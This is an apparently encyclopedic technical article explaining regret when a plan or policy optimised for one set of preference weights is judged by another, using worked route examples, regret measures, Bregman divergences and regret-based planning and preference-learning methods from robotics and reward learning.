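# The regret of policies optimised for one preference and evaluated under another

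## How a route chosen for one preference is scored by another

In decision theory and machine learning, regret is the loss from taking one option when a better one was available. Usually the same priorities are used to choose an option and to judge it, but they can differ when one party makes a plan and another has to live with it. For example, a navigation service may plan a route for an average driver that is then used by a driver with a bad back, or a delivery robot may plan with an estimate of its owner's priorities based on a few answers. The regret of one preference under another is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best available plan, with both judged by the priorities of the person affected.

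Engineers who plan robot motion use regret to decide which routes to compute in advance and which questions to ask a user. In AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, researchers use it to measure the damage when a system optimises the wrong objective. They all use the same underlying definitions but disagree about how much regret should count. Some judge a learned preference by regret, that is, by the behaviour it leads to. Others look at how closely the estimated priorities match the true ones, and a third group uses a distance between two scoring rules that sets an upper limit on regret.

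### Features, weights and cost

The computation starts from features, the measured properties of an option. The list of features of option s is written f(s), and for a route it might contain minutes of travel and points of discomfort. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) measures the discomfort of a trajectory by summing its squared jerk along the way, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) describes the driving of a simulated car by its heading, lane position, speed and distance from another car.

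A preference is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the cost of an option is the weighted sum:

c(s, w) = w · f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

The optimal option for w, written s\*(w), is the one with the lowest cost, and u(w) is that cost. Doubling every weight doubles every cost but doesn't change which option is optimal, so Botros and colleagues can require the weights to sum to 1 without loss of generality.

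Cross-evaluation takes two steps. First find the option that is optimal for one preference, w'. Then compute its cost with the weights of the other, w. The regret of w' under w is that cost minus the lowest cost achievable under w:

r(w'|w) = w · f(s\*(w')) − u(w)

The bar means "judged by". Regret is never negative, because u(w) is the minimum, and it is zero whenever the option picked for w' is also optimal for w. Regret depends on w' only through the option picked for it, so even quite different values of w' have the same regret if they lead to the same route.

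### Three routes and three travellers

Suppose three routes lead to the same place. Route A takes 10 minutes with 9 points of discomfort, B takes 13 minutes with 5 points, and C takes 20 minutes with 2. Three travellers weight minutes and discomfort differently: the fast traveller uses (0.8, 0.2), the balanced one (0.5, 0.5) and the calm one (0.2, 0.8). Route A's score for the fast traveller is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, where lower is better. The other scores follow in the same way. A route's regret for a traveller is its score minus the lowest score any route gets for that traveller.

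| Route | Judged by fast | Judged by balanced | Judged by calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 9) | cost 9.8, regret 0 | cost 9.5, regret 0.5 | cost 9.2, regret 3.6 |
| B (13, 5) | cost 11.4, regret 1.6 | cost 9.0, regret 0 | cost 6.6, regret 1.0 |
| C (20, 2) | cost 16.4, regret 6.6 | cost 11.0, regret 2.0 | cost 5.6, regret 0 |

Route A is optimal for the fast preference, B for balanced and C for calm. The entry for A under calm is therefore r(fast|calm), and the entry for C under fast is r(calm|fast).

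Those two entries differ, 3.6 against 6.6, even though the two preferences have mirrored weights, because on this map the routes differ more in minutes than in discomfort. C takes 10 minutes more than A and spares the traveller 7 points of discomfort. A calm traveller on A loses 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 in discomfort and gets back 0.2 × 10 = 2 in time, which leaves a regret of 3.6. A fast traveller on C loses 0.8 × 10 = 8 in time and gets back 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 in comfort, which leaves a regret of 6.6.

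Unlike regret, a measure based only on the weights is the same in both directions. Wilde and colleagues define the weight error as half of one minus the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which runs from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite). The weight error between fast and calm is 0.26 in either order. Balanced has a weight error of 0.07 with both fast and calm, but its regrets differ: 1.6 and 0.5 for the pair with fast, and 1.0 and 2.0 for the pair with calm. To get a single number for a pair of paths, Wilde and colleagues add the regrets in the two directions and call the sum the symmetric regret.

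At a weight of exactly 4/7 on minutes, routes A and B tie, and the regret of that preference under calm is 3.6 or 1.0 depending on how the planner breaks the tie. The weighted sum also leaves out some reasonable options. If a route of 16 minutes and 4 points were added, no other route would beat it on both features, but for any choice of weights either B or C would have a lower weighted sum. The model therefore cannot represent a traveller who likes that route best. Botros and colleagues acknowledge this limit of weighted sums in general.

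### From routes to policies

A route is a fixed line on a map, but many decisions are made in sequence, with chance affecting what happens between them. The standard model for such decisions is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In the map example in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), a state is an intersection and an action is a turn. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, often makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t.

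A policy also has features, which are the expected totals it accumulates. If a drive has a stretch of 6 minutes followed by one of 4, and γ is 0.9, its discounted minutes are 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. When the outcome is uncertain, the total is averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Shao and colleagues compare a road to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten, and 3 hours when there is an accident, with a subway ride that always takes an hour. Without discounting, the road takes 54 expected minutes and the subway 60, so a traveller who cares only about expected minutes should drive. For a traveller who dreads missing the flight, we need another feature, such as the chance of arriving very late.

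*Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) gives the general formula. Writing φ for the features of a single step, the expected discounted features of a policy π are

ψ(π) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

and the value of π under any weights w is w · ψ(π). This is the cost formula again with the sign turned round, because a reward function scores what an agent does so that more is better. The regret of a policy is then the best achievable value under w minus the value of the policy under w, and it comes out as a positive number just as before.

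Because the value splits this way, an agent that has estimated ψ for a policy can score that policy for a new preference with a single multiplication. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turned this into a transfer method. An agent that has solved several tasks evaluates each of its old policies under the weights of a new task, then in every state takes the action that scores highest in any of these evaluations. The resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as each of the old ones. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same step. A planner that had stored only A and C could serve the balanced traveller more crudely by cross-evaluating both and choosing A, with a regret of 0.5.

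The same calculation works without hand-picked features. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes a policy by its visitation frequencies, the total discounted probability of being in each state and taking each action there. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. This amounts to having one feature for every state-action pair, and the paper defines regret relative to a reward function by the same subtraction.

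### Difference, ratio or share

The papers use different measures of the gap. Botros and colleagues measure it as a difference. Wilde and colleagues define regret as the cost of the option under w divided by the lowest cost under w, so that 1 is perfect, and path error as this ratio minus 1. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, divides the difference by the attainable range, from the best policy to the worst, and calls the result proportional regret, which runs from 0 for the best available option to 1 for the worst.

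| Measure | A under calm | C under fast | Survives rescaling the weights | Survives adding a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 3.6 | 6.6 | no | yes |
| Ratio | 1.64 | 1.67 | yes | no |
| Share of range | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The fast traveller on C is far worse off than the calm traveller on A when regret is measured by the difference. The two are almost equal by the ratio, and exactly equal by the share because each is on the worst of the three routes for their preference. On route B, the measures disagree about which traveller is worse off. The difference is larger under fast (1.6) than under calm (1.0), but the ratio is smaller (1.16 against 1.18), and so is the share (0.24 against 0.28).

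The last two columns of the table explain much of this. Multiplying all of a traveller's weights by ten leaves the routes in the same order but makes every difference ten times larger, and Turner criticises the plain difference for this. Dividing by the optimal cost fixes the problem, but the resulting ratio depends on costs that all routes share. If every route began with the same 5-minute walk to the car, the choice between them would be unchanged and the differences would remain 3.6 and 6.6. The ratios would drop to 1.55 for A under calm and 1.48 for C under fast, reversing their order. The ratio is also undefined when the optimal cost is zero, and it needs rewriting when the numbers are rewards. Wilde and colleagues use one minus the ratio in their driving experiments, where the weights describe a reward.

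The constant has to be the same for every option, as a fixed charge per trip is. A fixed charge per minute doesn't qualify because the total is larger for longer routes, so it changes the weight on minutes.

Turner proves that proportional regret stays the same under both changes, but it depends on the worst available option. Adding a fourth route of 60 minutes and 30 points, which no sensible traveller would take, lowers the proportional regret of C under fast from 1 to 0.15 and of A under calm from 1 to 0.12, though neither traveller's journey changes.

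### Why comparison across people needs a common scale

Regrets within one column of the table can be compared because a single traveller judges all the routes. For the calm traveller, A's regret is 3.6 times B's, whatever number multiplies the weights. Regrets along a row can't be compared this way, because each belongs to a different traveller. Requiring each traveller's weights to sum to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the units. If travel time is recorded in hours instead of minutes, the weight on time must grow by a factor of 60 to keep the costs the same, so fast becomes (48, 0.2) and calm becomes (12, 0.8). When each pair is rescaled to sum to 1, C has a regret of 0.14 under fast and A has a regret of 0.28 under calm. With time in minutes, C's regret was the larger of the two, although the roads and the travellers were the same.

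One remedy is to measure everything in a single unit. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2018), in *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction*, state each weight in units of time. The weight on a rule, such as an area to avoid, is the delay a user would accept to have the robot respect it. In this example, the weights on time and discomfort become (1, 0.25) for the fast traveller and (1, 4) for the calm one. The fast traveller then loses the equivalent of 8.25 minutes on route C, and the calm traveller loses 18 on route A. Measured in discomfort instead, the losses are 33 points for the fast traveller and 4.5 for the calm one. Choosing either unit assumes that a minute, or a point of discomfort, matters equally to both people. Their choices of route cannot test that assumption, because multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number leaves every choice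 unchanged. Shao and colleagues let the size of the weights vary between users, but they use it to represent how finely a user can tell two policies apart, which is different from how much the user has at stake.

Even on a good common scale, regret is measured from the best available option. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that it therefore cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. Suppose the calm traveller currently takes a bus at a cost of 12. Sending her along A, at a cost of 9.2, is an improvement. If the bus has a cost of 7 instead, the same route leaves her worse off, though its regret is still 3.6. They propose comparing the value an agent attains with the value attained if no one deploys it. They also question using the worst case as the other end of the scale. In their example from the computer game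 Minecraft, a designer wants a city and dreads buildings shaped like giant spiders. An empty world is catastrophic compared with the city but far better than the spiders. If the ideal city has a value of 100, the empty world 0 and the spider city −9,900, the empty world's proportional regret is only 0.01.

### Other things called regret

In online learning, where a program makes repeated decisions and sees the results as it goes, regret usually means the total loss from the learner's actions minus the total loss from the best single action in hindsight. If the calm traveller tries A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, her cumulative regret is 3.6 + 1.0 + 0 = 4.6. The same preference is used to score every choice, and her regret comes from not yet knowing the routes. Cross-evaluated regret comes from planning perfectly for the wrong weights, so it can occur even when the traveller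 knows the roads.

In some models of travel choice, regret is a feeling. These models assume that a traveller who expects to be annoyed at missing a quicker road will avoid routes that compare badly with their rivals on some attribute, so anticipated regret helps explain why someone picks B. The r(w'|w) in the table, by contrast, is a difference the analyst calculates, and its value of 3.6 doesn't depend on whether anyone feels regret.

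A third use of "regret", the easiest to confuse with the one here, appears in models of how people answer questions such as which of two clips shows a robot doing better. One hypothesis is that people add up the reward in each clip and prefer the higher total. Another is that they compare how far each clip falls short of the best the robot could have done from where it started, and prefer the one with less regret. Under the second hypothesis, a person can prefer a robot that acts well from a bad starting point to one that acts badly from a good one. This regret is measured by the person's own preference alone, and it is used to explain their answers rather than to grade the result.

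### Learning a preference, and getting the objective wrong

People find it hard to put numbers on what they care about, so engineers usually estimate the weights. Reward learning is the inference of a person's reward function from choices, rankings, corrections or demonstrations. In the simplest version, each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights. A traveller who picks B over A shows that 4 points of discomfort outweigh 3 minutes, so her weight on minutes is at most 4/7, or about 0.57. If she also picks B over C, then 7 minutes outweigh 3 points and the weight is at least 0.3. The remaining interval is wide, but B is optimal everywhere in it, so two answers are enough to identify the best route. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2018) call such a set of weights an equivalence region. If the best option is still uncertain, a planner can choose the one that minimises the largest regret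 still possible, a rule that Regan and Boutilier trace to the statistician Leonard Savage.

All of this assumes that the model of the traveller is right. Misspecification is a false assumption in the objective or its estimation, such as a missing feature or a wrong account of how people choose. Suppose route A has a toll that the model omits, and a traveller with the fast weights picks B because she refuses to pay. The estimated weight on minutes will then be too low, and more answers of the same kind will only increase confidence in the wrong estimate. When the toll is lifted, the policy still sends her along B, at a regret of 1.6 by her own weights. The mistake can also lie in what people report as valuable. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a small decision process in which the learned reward values an intermediate step as though it were a goal, and proves that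 a policy optimal for that reward can be severely misaligned with the true one.

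## How regret grows as two preferences move apart

Among the three travellers, regret is largest between fast and calm, and smaller between either of them and balanced, who stands in the middle. To follow how it grows, let t be the weight on minutes and 1 − t the weight on discomfort, so that calm is t = 0.2, balanced is 0.5 and fast is 0.8. The cost of each route is then a straight line in t:

A: 9 + t

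B: 5 + 8t

C: 2 + 18t

The lowest cost u follows C's line up to t = 0.3, then B's line up to t = 4/7 (about 0.571), then A's. Its slope only falls, from 18 to 8 to 1, so u is concave. Botros and colleagues point out that u is concave for any number of features and any set of options, because a minimum of linear functions is always concave.

Concavity means that the best route for a traveller with mixed priorities has a relatively high cost. Balanced lies halfway between fast and calm, but its lowest cost is 9.0, while the average of the other two lowest costs is 7.7. Its cost is higher because the balanced traveller has to find one route for both concerns, while fast and calm each get a route that suits them.

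### Regret as the gap under a tangent

The tangent to u at w' is the straight line that touches u there (with more features, a flat surface). Its slope is f(s'), the features of the option s' that is optimal for w'. Its height at any other preference w is w · f(s'), the cost of s' judged by w. Subtracting u(w) from this cost gives the regret, so r(w'|w) is the vertical gap at w between u and its tangent at w'. For example, the tangent at the fast preference is A's line, 9 + t. At the calm preference, this line has height 9.2 and u is 5.6, so the regret is 3.6, as before.

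A straight line minus a concave function is convex, meaning its slope never falls. Botros and colleagues conclude that the regret of a fixed w' is convex in the judging preference w. Route A has no regret for any traveller with t above 4/7. Its regret rises by 0.07 for every 0.01 that t drops below 4/7, and by 0.17 for every 0.01 below 0.3. Because regret is convex, the largest regret of a single route over a range of preferences always occurs at an end of the range, or at a corner if there are more than two features.

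Regret never falls as the planner's estimate moves away from the true weights in a straight line, but it rises in steps, so it is not convex in the estimate. For example, with calm as the preference used for evaluation, regret stays at zero as the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.3, where it jumps to 1.0. It jumps again to 3.6 at 4/7.

### The link to Bregman divergence

Mathematicians call the gap between a convex function and its tangent a Bregman divergence. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) writes it, for a convex function G, as

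D(p, q) = G(p) − [G(q) + G′(q) · (p − q)]

where the bracket is the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. If G is u turned upside down (G = −u), then D(w, w') is r(w'|w). The usual application is forecasting. A forecaster who believes p but reports q loses an expected score of D(p, q), much as a traveller with weights w loses r(w'|w) when the planner works from w'.

A Bregman divergence can differ in the two directions, and going from one point to another can give a larger divergence than the sum of the steps between them, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a navigation company treats its calm users as balanced, at a regret of 1.0, and later merges balanced users with fast ones, at a regret of 0.5. The calm users now travel on route A with a regret of 3.6, more than twice the sum of the two earlier regrets.

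*Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) discusses an identity for average regret that can be applied to a group of travellers. Their average regret on any route equals their average regret on the route that is best for the group's mean weights, plus the regret of the chosen route under those mean weights. For example, the mean of the fast, balanced and calm weights is balanced, for which route B is best. Route B gives the three travellers an average regret of 0.87, and route A gives them 1.37, which is 0.87 plus A's regret of 0.5 under the balanced weights. If the travellers' costs are on a common scale, no single route can have a lower average regret than the one that is best for their mean weights.

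The same 2017 paper proves that regret is a Bregman divergence in the strict sense exactly when the optimal-value function is differentiable, and *Proper Scoring and Sufficiency* (2015) shows that a unique optimal action for every state is enough for that. With three routes, u has kinks at 0.3 and 4/7, where two routes tie, so it is not differentiable there. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) handles kinks by fixing one permitted slope at each point, which for a planner amounts to a tie-breaking rule. *Quantum Information on Spectral Sets* (2017) instead takes the smallest regret among the tied actions, so the preference at 4/7 would have a regret of 1.0 under calm instead of 3.6. *Bayesian Confidence Recalibration and Research-Equilibrium Criticality* (2026) represents evaluators by whole functions rather than lists of weights, and proves that the loss from using another evaluator's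 action is still a generalised Bregman divergence. This loss is zero only if the action is also optimal for the evaluator using it.

### Adding the two directions

Let s' be optimal for w' and s\* optimal for w. The two regrets are

r(w'|w) = w · f(s') − w · f(s\*)

r(w|w') = w' · f(s\*) − w' · f(s')

and adding them gives

r(w'|w) + r(w|w') = (w − w') · (f(s') − f(s\*)).

For calm and fast, the weights differ by (−0.6, 0.6) and the features of A and C differ by (−10, 7). The product is 6 + 4.2 = 10.2, which matches 3.6 + 6.6. The identity holds for regret measured as a difference, but not for the symmetric regret that Wilde and colleagues use, which is a sum of ratios.

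Neither regret can be negative, so each is at most the sum. A product of two lists of numbers is also never larger than the product of their lengths. Therefore

r(w'|w) ≤ ‖w − w'‖ × D

where ‖w − w'‖ is the straight-line distance between the weights and D is the largest distance between the features of any two options. Regret is at most the weight error times the spread of the features. For fast and calm the limit is 0.85 × 12.2 = 10.4, well above the actual regrets of 3.6 and 6.6.

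Weight error here means the distance between the two weight vectors. The angle-based measure in the earlier examples can make the same error look smaller. If both vectors have length 1, the distance is twice the square root of the angle-based error, so an angle-based error of 0.01 is a distance of 0.2. The limit on the loss also depends on D, and without a cap on D the loss can be unbounded even when the weights are almost perfectly aligned. A feature missing from the estimate counts as a weight of zero, which adds its full true weight to the error.

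Planners often stop before they reach the optimum. Suppose that the planner, working from w', returns an option ŝ that costs at most ε more than u(w'). The same steps then give

w · f(ŝ) − u(w) ≤ ‖w − w'‖ × D + ε

so the allowance for poor optimisation is simply added to the allowance for wrong weights. More computing time can shrink ε but leaves the other term as it was. It may even raise the actual regret. A planner working from the fast preference that stops at route B, with ε = 1.6, leaves a calm traveller with a regret of 1.0, and if it carries on to A the regret becomes 3.6.

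### Switching points and regions that share a route

When there are only a few routes, the size of the weight error does not predict the regret well. Suppose the true weight on minutes is 0.55, so B is optimal at a cost of 9.4. An estimate of 0.31 is off by 0.24 but still leads to B, so the regret is zero, although the general limit would allow 4.1. An estimate of 0.60 is off by only 0.05, but it is on the other side of the switching point at 0.571, so it leads to A at a cost of 9.55, a regret of 0.15. Any estimate past that point that leads to A gives the same regret, including 0.95. The regret depends on how far the true weight is from the switching point: 7 × (0.571 − 0.55) = 0.15, where 7 is the difference between the slopes of A and B.

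Wilde (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, proves that equivalence regions, the sets of weights that share an optimal route, are convex. A route is optimal where its cost is no higher than that of any other route. Each of these comparisons restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary, so the region that satisfies all of them is convex. If two preferences share an optimal route, that route is also optimal for every preference between them. An engineer who finds that route B is optimal at t = 0.31 and t = 0.55 therefore knows that it is optimal at t = 0.4 without testing it.

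Listing the regions on a real road network is hard because the number of possible paths is enormous. On some networks, a single region has a separate boundary for each of the other paths from start to goal. Wilde proves that counting the boundaries of one region is #P-complete, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely to exist.

With continuous controls, the regions of preferences that share an optimal path can shrink until each preference has its own, though the behaviour may still fall into a few kinds. In a simulated driving task, Wilde drew random weights, and no two led to identical paths. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors, which compare costs, took almost discrete values.

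### Why small errors cost little in smooth problems

Suppose a driver can choose any duration x, and discomfort is 1/x because hurrying is unpleasant. With weights w₁ on duration and w₂ on discomfort, the weighted sum w₁x + w₂/x is lowest at x = √(w₂/w₁), where it equals 2√(w₁w₂). If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the best duration is 1 and the sum is 1. An estimate of (0.6, 0.4) leads to a duration of 0.816 and a regret of about 0.0206. Halving the error, with an estimate of (0.55, 0.45), leads to a duration of 0.905 and cuts the regret to about 0.0050, roughly a quarter as much.

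This follows from the identity for the sum of the two regrets, which equals the difference in weights times the difference in features. In a smooth problem, the difference in features is roughly proportional to the difference in weights, so each regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error. For a small error Δ in t, each regret is about half the curvature of u times Δ², where the curvature is the rate at which the slope of u falls. In this example the curvature at t = 0.5 is 4, so each regret is about 2Δ².

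Curvature varies, though, so errors of the same size can produce different amounts of regret. If the true weight on duration is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.95, the regret is 0.042, over eight times the regret from an error of 0.05 when the true weight is in the middle of the range. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes the same effect for probability forecasts. With a quadratic value function, the curvature is constant and regret always equals the squared error. With a logarithmic one, the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so the same error produces far more regret when the right forecast is close to certainty.

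Maps with a few routes also follow the square law on average. If the true value of t is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every estimate is 0.1 too high, the mean regret over the three routes is 0.085. With an error of 0.05, it is 0.021. However, the loss is distributed very differently. With an error of 0.1, four in five travellers lose nothing, because no switching point lies between their true weight and the estimate. The rest lose 0.43 on average and up to 1.0. Halving the error only halves the worst loss, to 0.5, rather than quartering it. A company concerned with its average customer can therefore tolerate rough estimates more easily than one that must protect every customer.

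### Storing a few routes for every preference

Planning a new route for each user can be slow, so engineers would like to prepare a small set of routes in advance. Planning for evenly spaced weights, the obvious method, may produce many nearly identical routes. Botros and colleagues instead look for a set of at most K weights that minimises the regret of the worst-served preference, given that each user receives the best of the resulting routes for them.

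Finding the worst-served preference is hard. Wilde proves that a related task, finding the permitted weights under which a given path has the largest regret, is NP-complete on a road graph. The algorithm of Botros and colleagues replaces the regret with an upper bound that is easy to compute.

The algorithm first plans for each feature alone, which gives A for minutes and C for discomfort. The lines of A and C cross at t = 0.41, where both routes have a cost of 9.41, so a traveller there gains least from having only these two routes. The algorithm hasn't yet computed the optimal cost u at that point, but it has found that u is 2 at t = 0 and 10 at t = 1. Because u is concave, it can't fall below the straight line between those values, which is at 5.29 when t = 0.41. The regret there is therefore at most 9.41 − 5.29 = 4.12.

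Next, the algorithm plans for t = 0.41 and finds B. This splits the range in two at the new weight, and the limit drops to 0.81 in both parts. All three routes are now in the set, so the true largest regret is already zero, but the algorithm can't confirm this until it has planned twice more, at the switching points. With n features, it works with groups of n weights (triangles when n = 3). It computes the limit for each group by linear programming, a fast standard method for problems with a linear objective and linear constraints, and splits the group with the highest limit.

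The highest limit on regret that remains when the algorithm stops holds for every possible preference, including those the algorithm never tried. A user can also choose a tolerable regret and run the algorithm until this limit falls to that level. As K grows, the regret approaches zero.

*Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Wilde and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and claims that, in discrete problems, the chosen set has zero regret if K is at least the number of straight pieces of u. This looks slightly too strong. For example, a fourth route of 11.2 minutes and 7.2 points would be optimal between t = 0.55 and t = 0.60. After finding A, C and B, the algorithm would have the same limit of 0.81 on both sides and might compute its fourth plan at t = 0.3, where it would find B or C again. A traveller at t = 0.571 would then have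 a regret of 0.09.

### Results in simulation

The 2022 paper tests the method on a Dubins vehicle, a simple model of a car that drives forward and has a minimum turning radius. With three features (path length, total squared jerk and peak jerk) and random destinations, the method gave a median regret of 0.17 using three plans in addition to the single-feature ones. Uniformly sampled weights gave 0.23 even with ten additional plans. When regret was measured as a ratio to the optimal cost, the figures were 1.08 and 1.16.

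For the 2024 version, Botros and colleagues recorded the largest regret over 1,000 random preferences in each problem. They also included a rival method, the adaptive weighted sum, which places new solutions in the largest gaps between existing ones. The table gives the mean of those largest regrets, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2022 medians.

| Features | Extra plans | Uniform weights | Adaptive weighted sum | Regret-based |
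|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Much of the advantage comes from the curvature of u. In one example with two features and seven plans, most of the uniform weights fell where u is almost straight and neighbouring preferences have nearly the same optimal trajectory, and few fell where u bends sharply. The regret-based set put more plans in the bend and cut the largest regret to about a tenth. With a single extra plan, the method is less dependable. For three features, its mean was slightly better than the adaptive method's (0.76 against 0.83), but its 95th percentile was worse (1.61 against 1.41).

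The tangent argument relies on exact optima, which aren't available for every problem. Botros and colleagues also used a search heuristic on a routing task with 20 robots, 20 stops and deadlines. They couldn't compute the true optimum, so they measured regret against a much longer search. The original algorithm stopped making progress after three rounds, and uniform sampling eventually overtook it. Their revised version keeps every solution found so far and gives each preference the best of them. The cost of that best solution is again a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave and the method works as before. With 1,000 search steps per plan, the revised version needed 5 extra plans to reach the regret that uniform sampling reached with 20. With 10 steps its lead was smaller, and Botros and colleagues concede that uniform sampling can be more robust when the solver is unreliable.

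The revised version also guarantees that, if the heuristic's solutions never cost more than α times the optimum, every preference has a stored solution that costs at most α(β + 1) times the optimum for that preference. Here β is the largest regret limit as a share of the cost. If the heuristic is within 10% of the optimum and β is 0.05, the stored solution costs at most 1.1 × 1.05 = 1.155 times the optimum, or 15.5% more.

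Some preferences are more common than others, and hardly anyone cares about comfort alone. Another variant therefore multiplies the limit on regret for each group of weights by the probability that a user belongs to that group. With three features and ten extra plans, its largest regret after weighting by likelihood averaged 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the original algorithm and 0.11 for uniform weights. Drawing the weights from the distribution of users gave 0.23, because the draws clustered around the most typical user. However, the published guarantee for the variant that multiplies by probability seems unsound, because splitting a group lowers the probability of each part, which lowers the supposed limit even if the regret at some point inside hasn't changed.

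Botros and colleagues then used the stored trajectories to learn preferences. A simulated user with hidden weights chose between two trajectories in each of ten rounds, always picking the one with the lower cost. Learning from the regret-based set ended with smaller errors than learning from sets built with uniform weights, whether the program picked its questions at random or by regret. The uniform sets sometimes contained no trajectory close to the user's optimum, in which case further answers couldn't help. Enlarging those sets didn't fix this, and larger sets of either kind made learning slightly slower.

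## The case for judging a learned preference by the behaviour it produces

Wilde and colleagues argue that users don't care which weights a robot's planner uses, and judge the robot by how close its behaviour comes to what they think best. A traveller on route B can't tell whether the planner gave her minutes a weight of 0.31 or 0.55, because her journey is the same either way. An estimate closer to the true weight can also produce a worse route. When the true weight was 0.55, the estimate of 0.60 led to the wrong route, but the more distant estimate of 0.31 led to the right one.

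### Matching what an expert does

An early version of this position comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They remark that they can drive competently but couldn't write down the weights for driving well. In apprenticeship learning, an expert demonstrates the task instead. The method assumes that the expert is trying to maximise an unknown weighted sum of known features, and looks for a policy π whose expected discounted features ψ(π) are close to the expert's, ψ(E). If the two lists are at most ε apart, then for every w of length at most 1

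|w · ψ(π) − w · ψ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖ψ(π) − ψ(E)‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose the expert's route takes 13 minutes and has 5 points of discomfort, and the learned route takes 13.3 minutes and has 5.4 points. The routes' features are 0.5 apart, so none of the three travellers can lose more than 0.5 by taking the learned route instead, and the balanced one loses 0.35. This limit holds for all three, so the planner can be used without identifying which traveller it is serving.

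The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then searches for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is at most ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. At the end, a designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the program can mix them by choosing one at random before each run. The guarantee holds even if the weights are wrong.

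However, the guarantee only concerns averages. Suppose a driver always uses the route of 16 minutes and 4 discomfort points, which isn't optimal for any weights. A program that takes A on 2 trips in 19, B on 8 and C on 9 matches her average minutes and discomfort exactly but never drives her route. The guarantee also compares the policy with the expert, so it limits regret only if the expert is close to optimal.

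Abbeel and Ng used a driving simulator in which one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies broadly reproduced every style. For the collision style, the learned policy's collision feature was 0.13, close to the demonstrator's 0.12, but its middle-lane share was 0.32, compared with the demonstrator's 0.47. Abbeel and Ng couldn't calculate regret because nobody had specified a true reward for these styles.

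### Path error as the target

Wilde and Kulić apply the same idea to choices between routes. A warehouse operator marks areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits, without saying how much each rule matters. In one example, a robot takes 62 seconds if it obeys every rule and 46 if it crosses one area marked to avoid. The operator compares routes like these, and Wilde and Kulić score the learned route by its path error (the cost ratio minus 1) under the operator's true weights.

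Judging the learned weights by the route they produce lets the planner stop once all the weights still allowed share a best route. It never has to learn the weight of a rule about an aisle that no sensible route would use. In tests on layouts of real industrial facilities, with simulated operators who never made a mistake, the search converged after 4 to 9 rounds with 5 rules and after 11 rounds with 20.

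### Asking about the costliest mistake

Most earlier methods chose questions that would reduce the uncertainty about the weights. The entropy method, for example, shows the pair of paths whose comparison should reveal the most about them. Wilde and colleagues instead look for the pair of paths that would be most costly to confuse. Their 2020 algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of possible weights at random and compute the optimal path for each.
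2. For every pair of weights, compute the symmetric regret (the sum of the regrets in the two directions) and multiply it by the probability of each of the two preferences, given the answers so far.
3. Show the user the two paths from the pair with the highest score.
4. Multiply the probability of every preference that agrees with the user's answer by 0.85 and of every other by 0.15, then rescale. This assumes that users answer correctly 85% of the time.
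5. Repeat until the questions run out. Then average the weights by their probabilities and return the path that is optimal for the average.

Suppose the planner considers only the fast, balanced and calm preferences, equally likely at first, and measures regret as a difference. The symmetric regret is 10.2 for the fast and calm pair, 3.0 for balanced and calm, and 2.1 for fast and balanced, so the planner first asks the traveller to choose between A and C. A balanced traveller picks A. The fast preference also favours A, so the probabilities of fast and balanced rise to 0.46 each and that of calm drops to 0.08. Multiplied by these probabilities, the regret is 0.44 for the fast and balanced pair and 0.38 for fast and calm, so the planner next asks about A and B. She picks B, which raises the probability of balanced to 0.74 and leaves 0.13 for each of the others. The average weight on minutes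 is then 0.5, for which B is optimal.

The published formula uses ratios, and a ratio of 1 means no loss, so a preference paired with itself has a symmetric regret of 2 instead of 0. After the same two answers, the balanced preference paired with itself would score 1.09, far more than any pair of different preferences, and a planner using the formula as published would ask the traveller to choose between B and B. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would fix this. The driving experiments avoid the problem because they use one minus a ratio of rewards, and later versions of the method use differences.

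### The learning experiments

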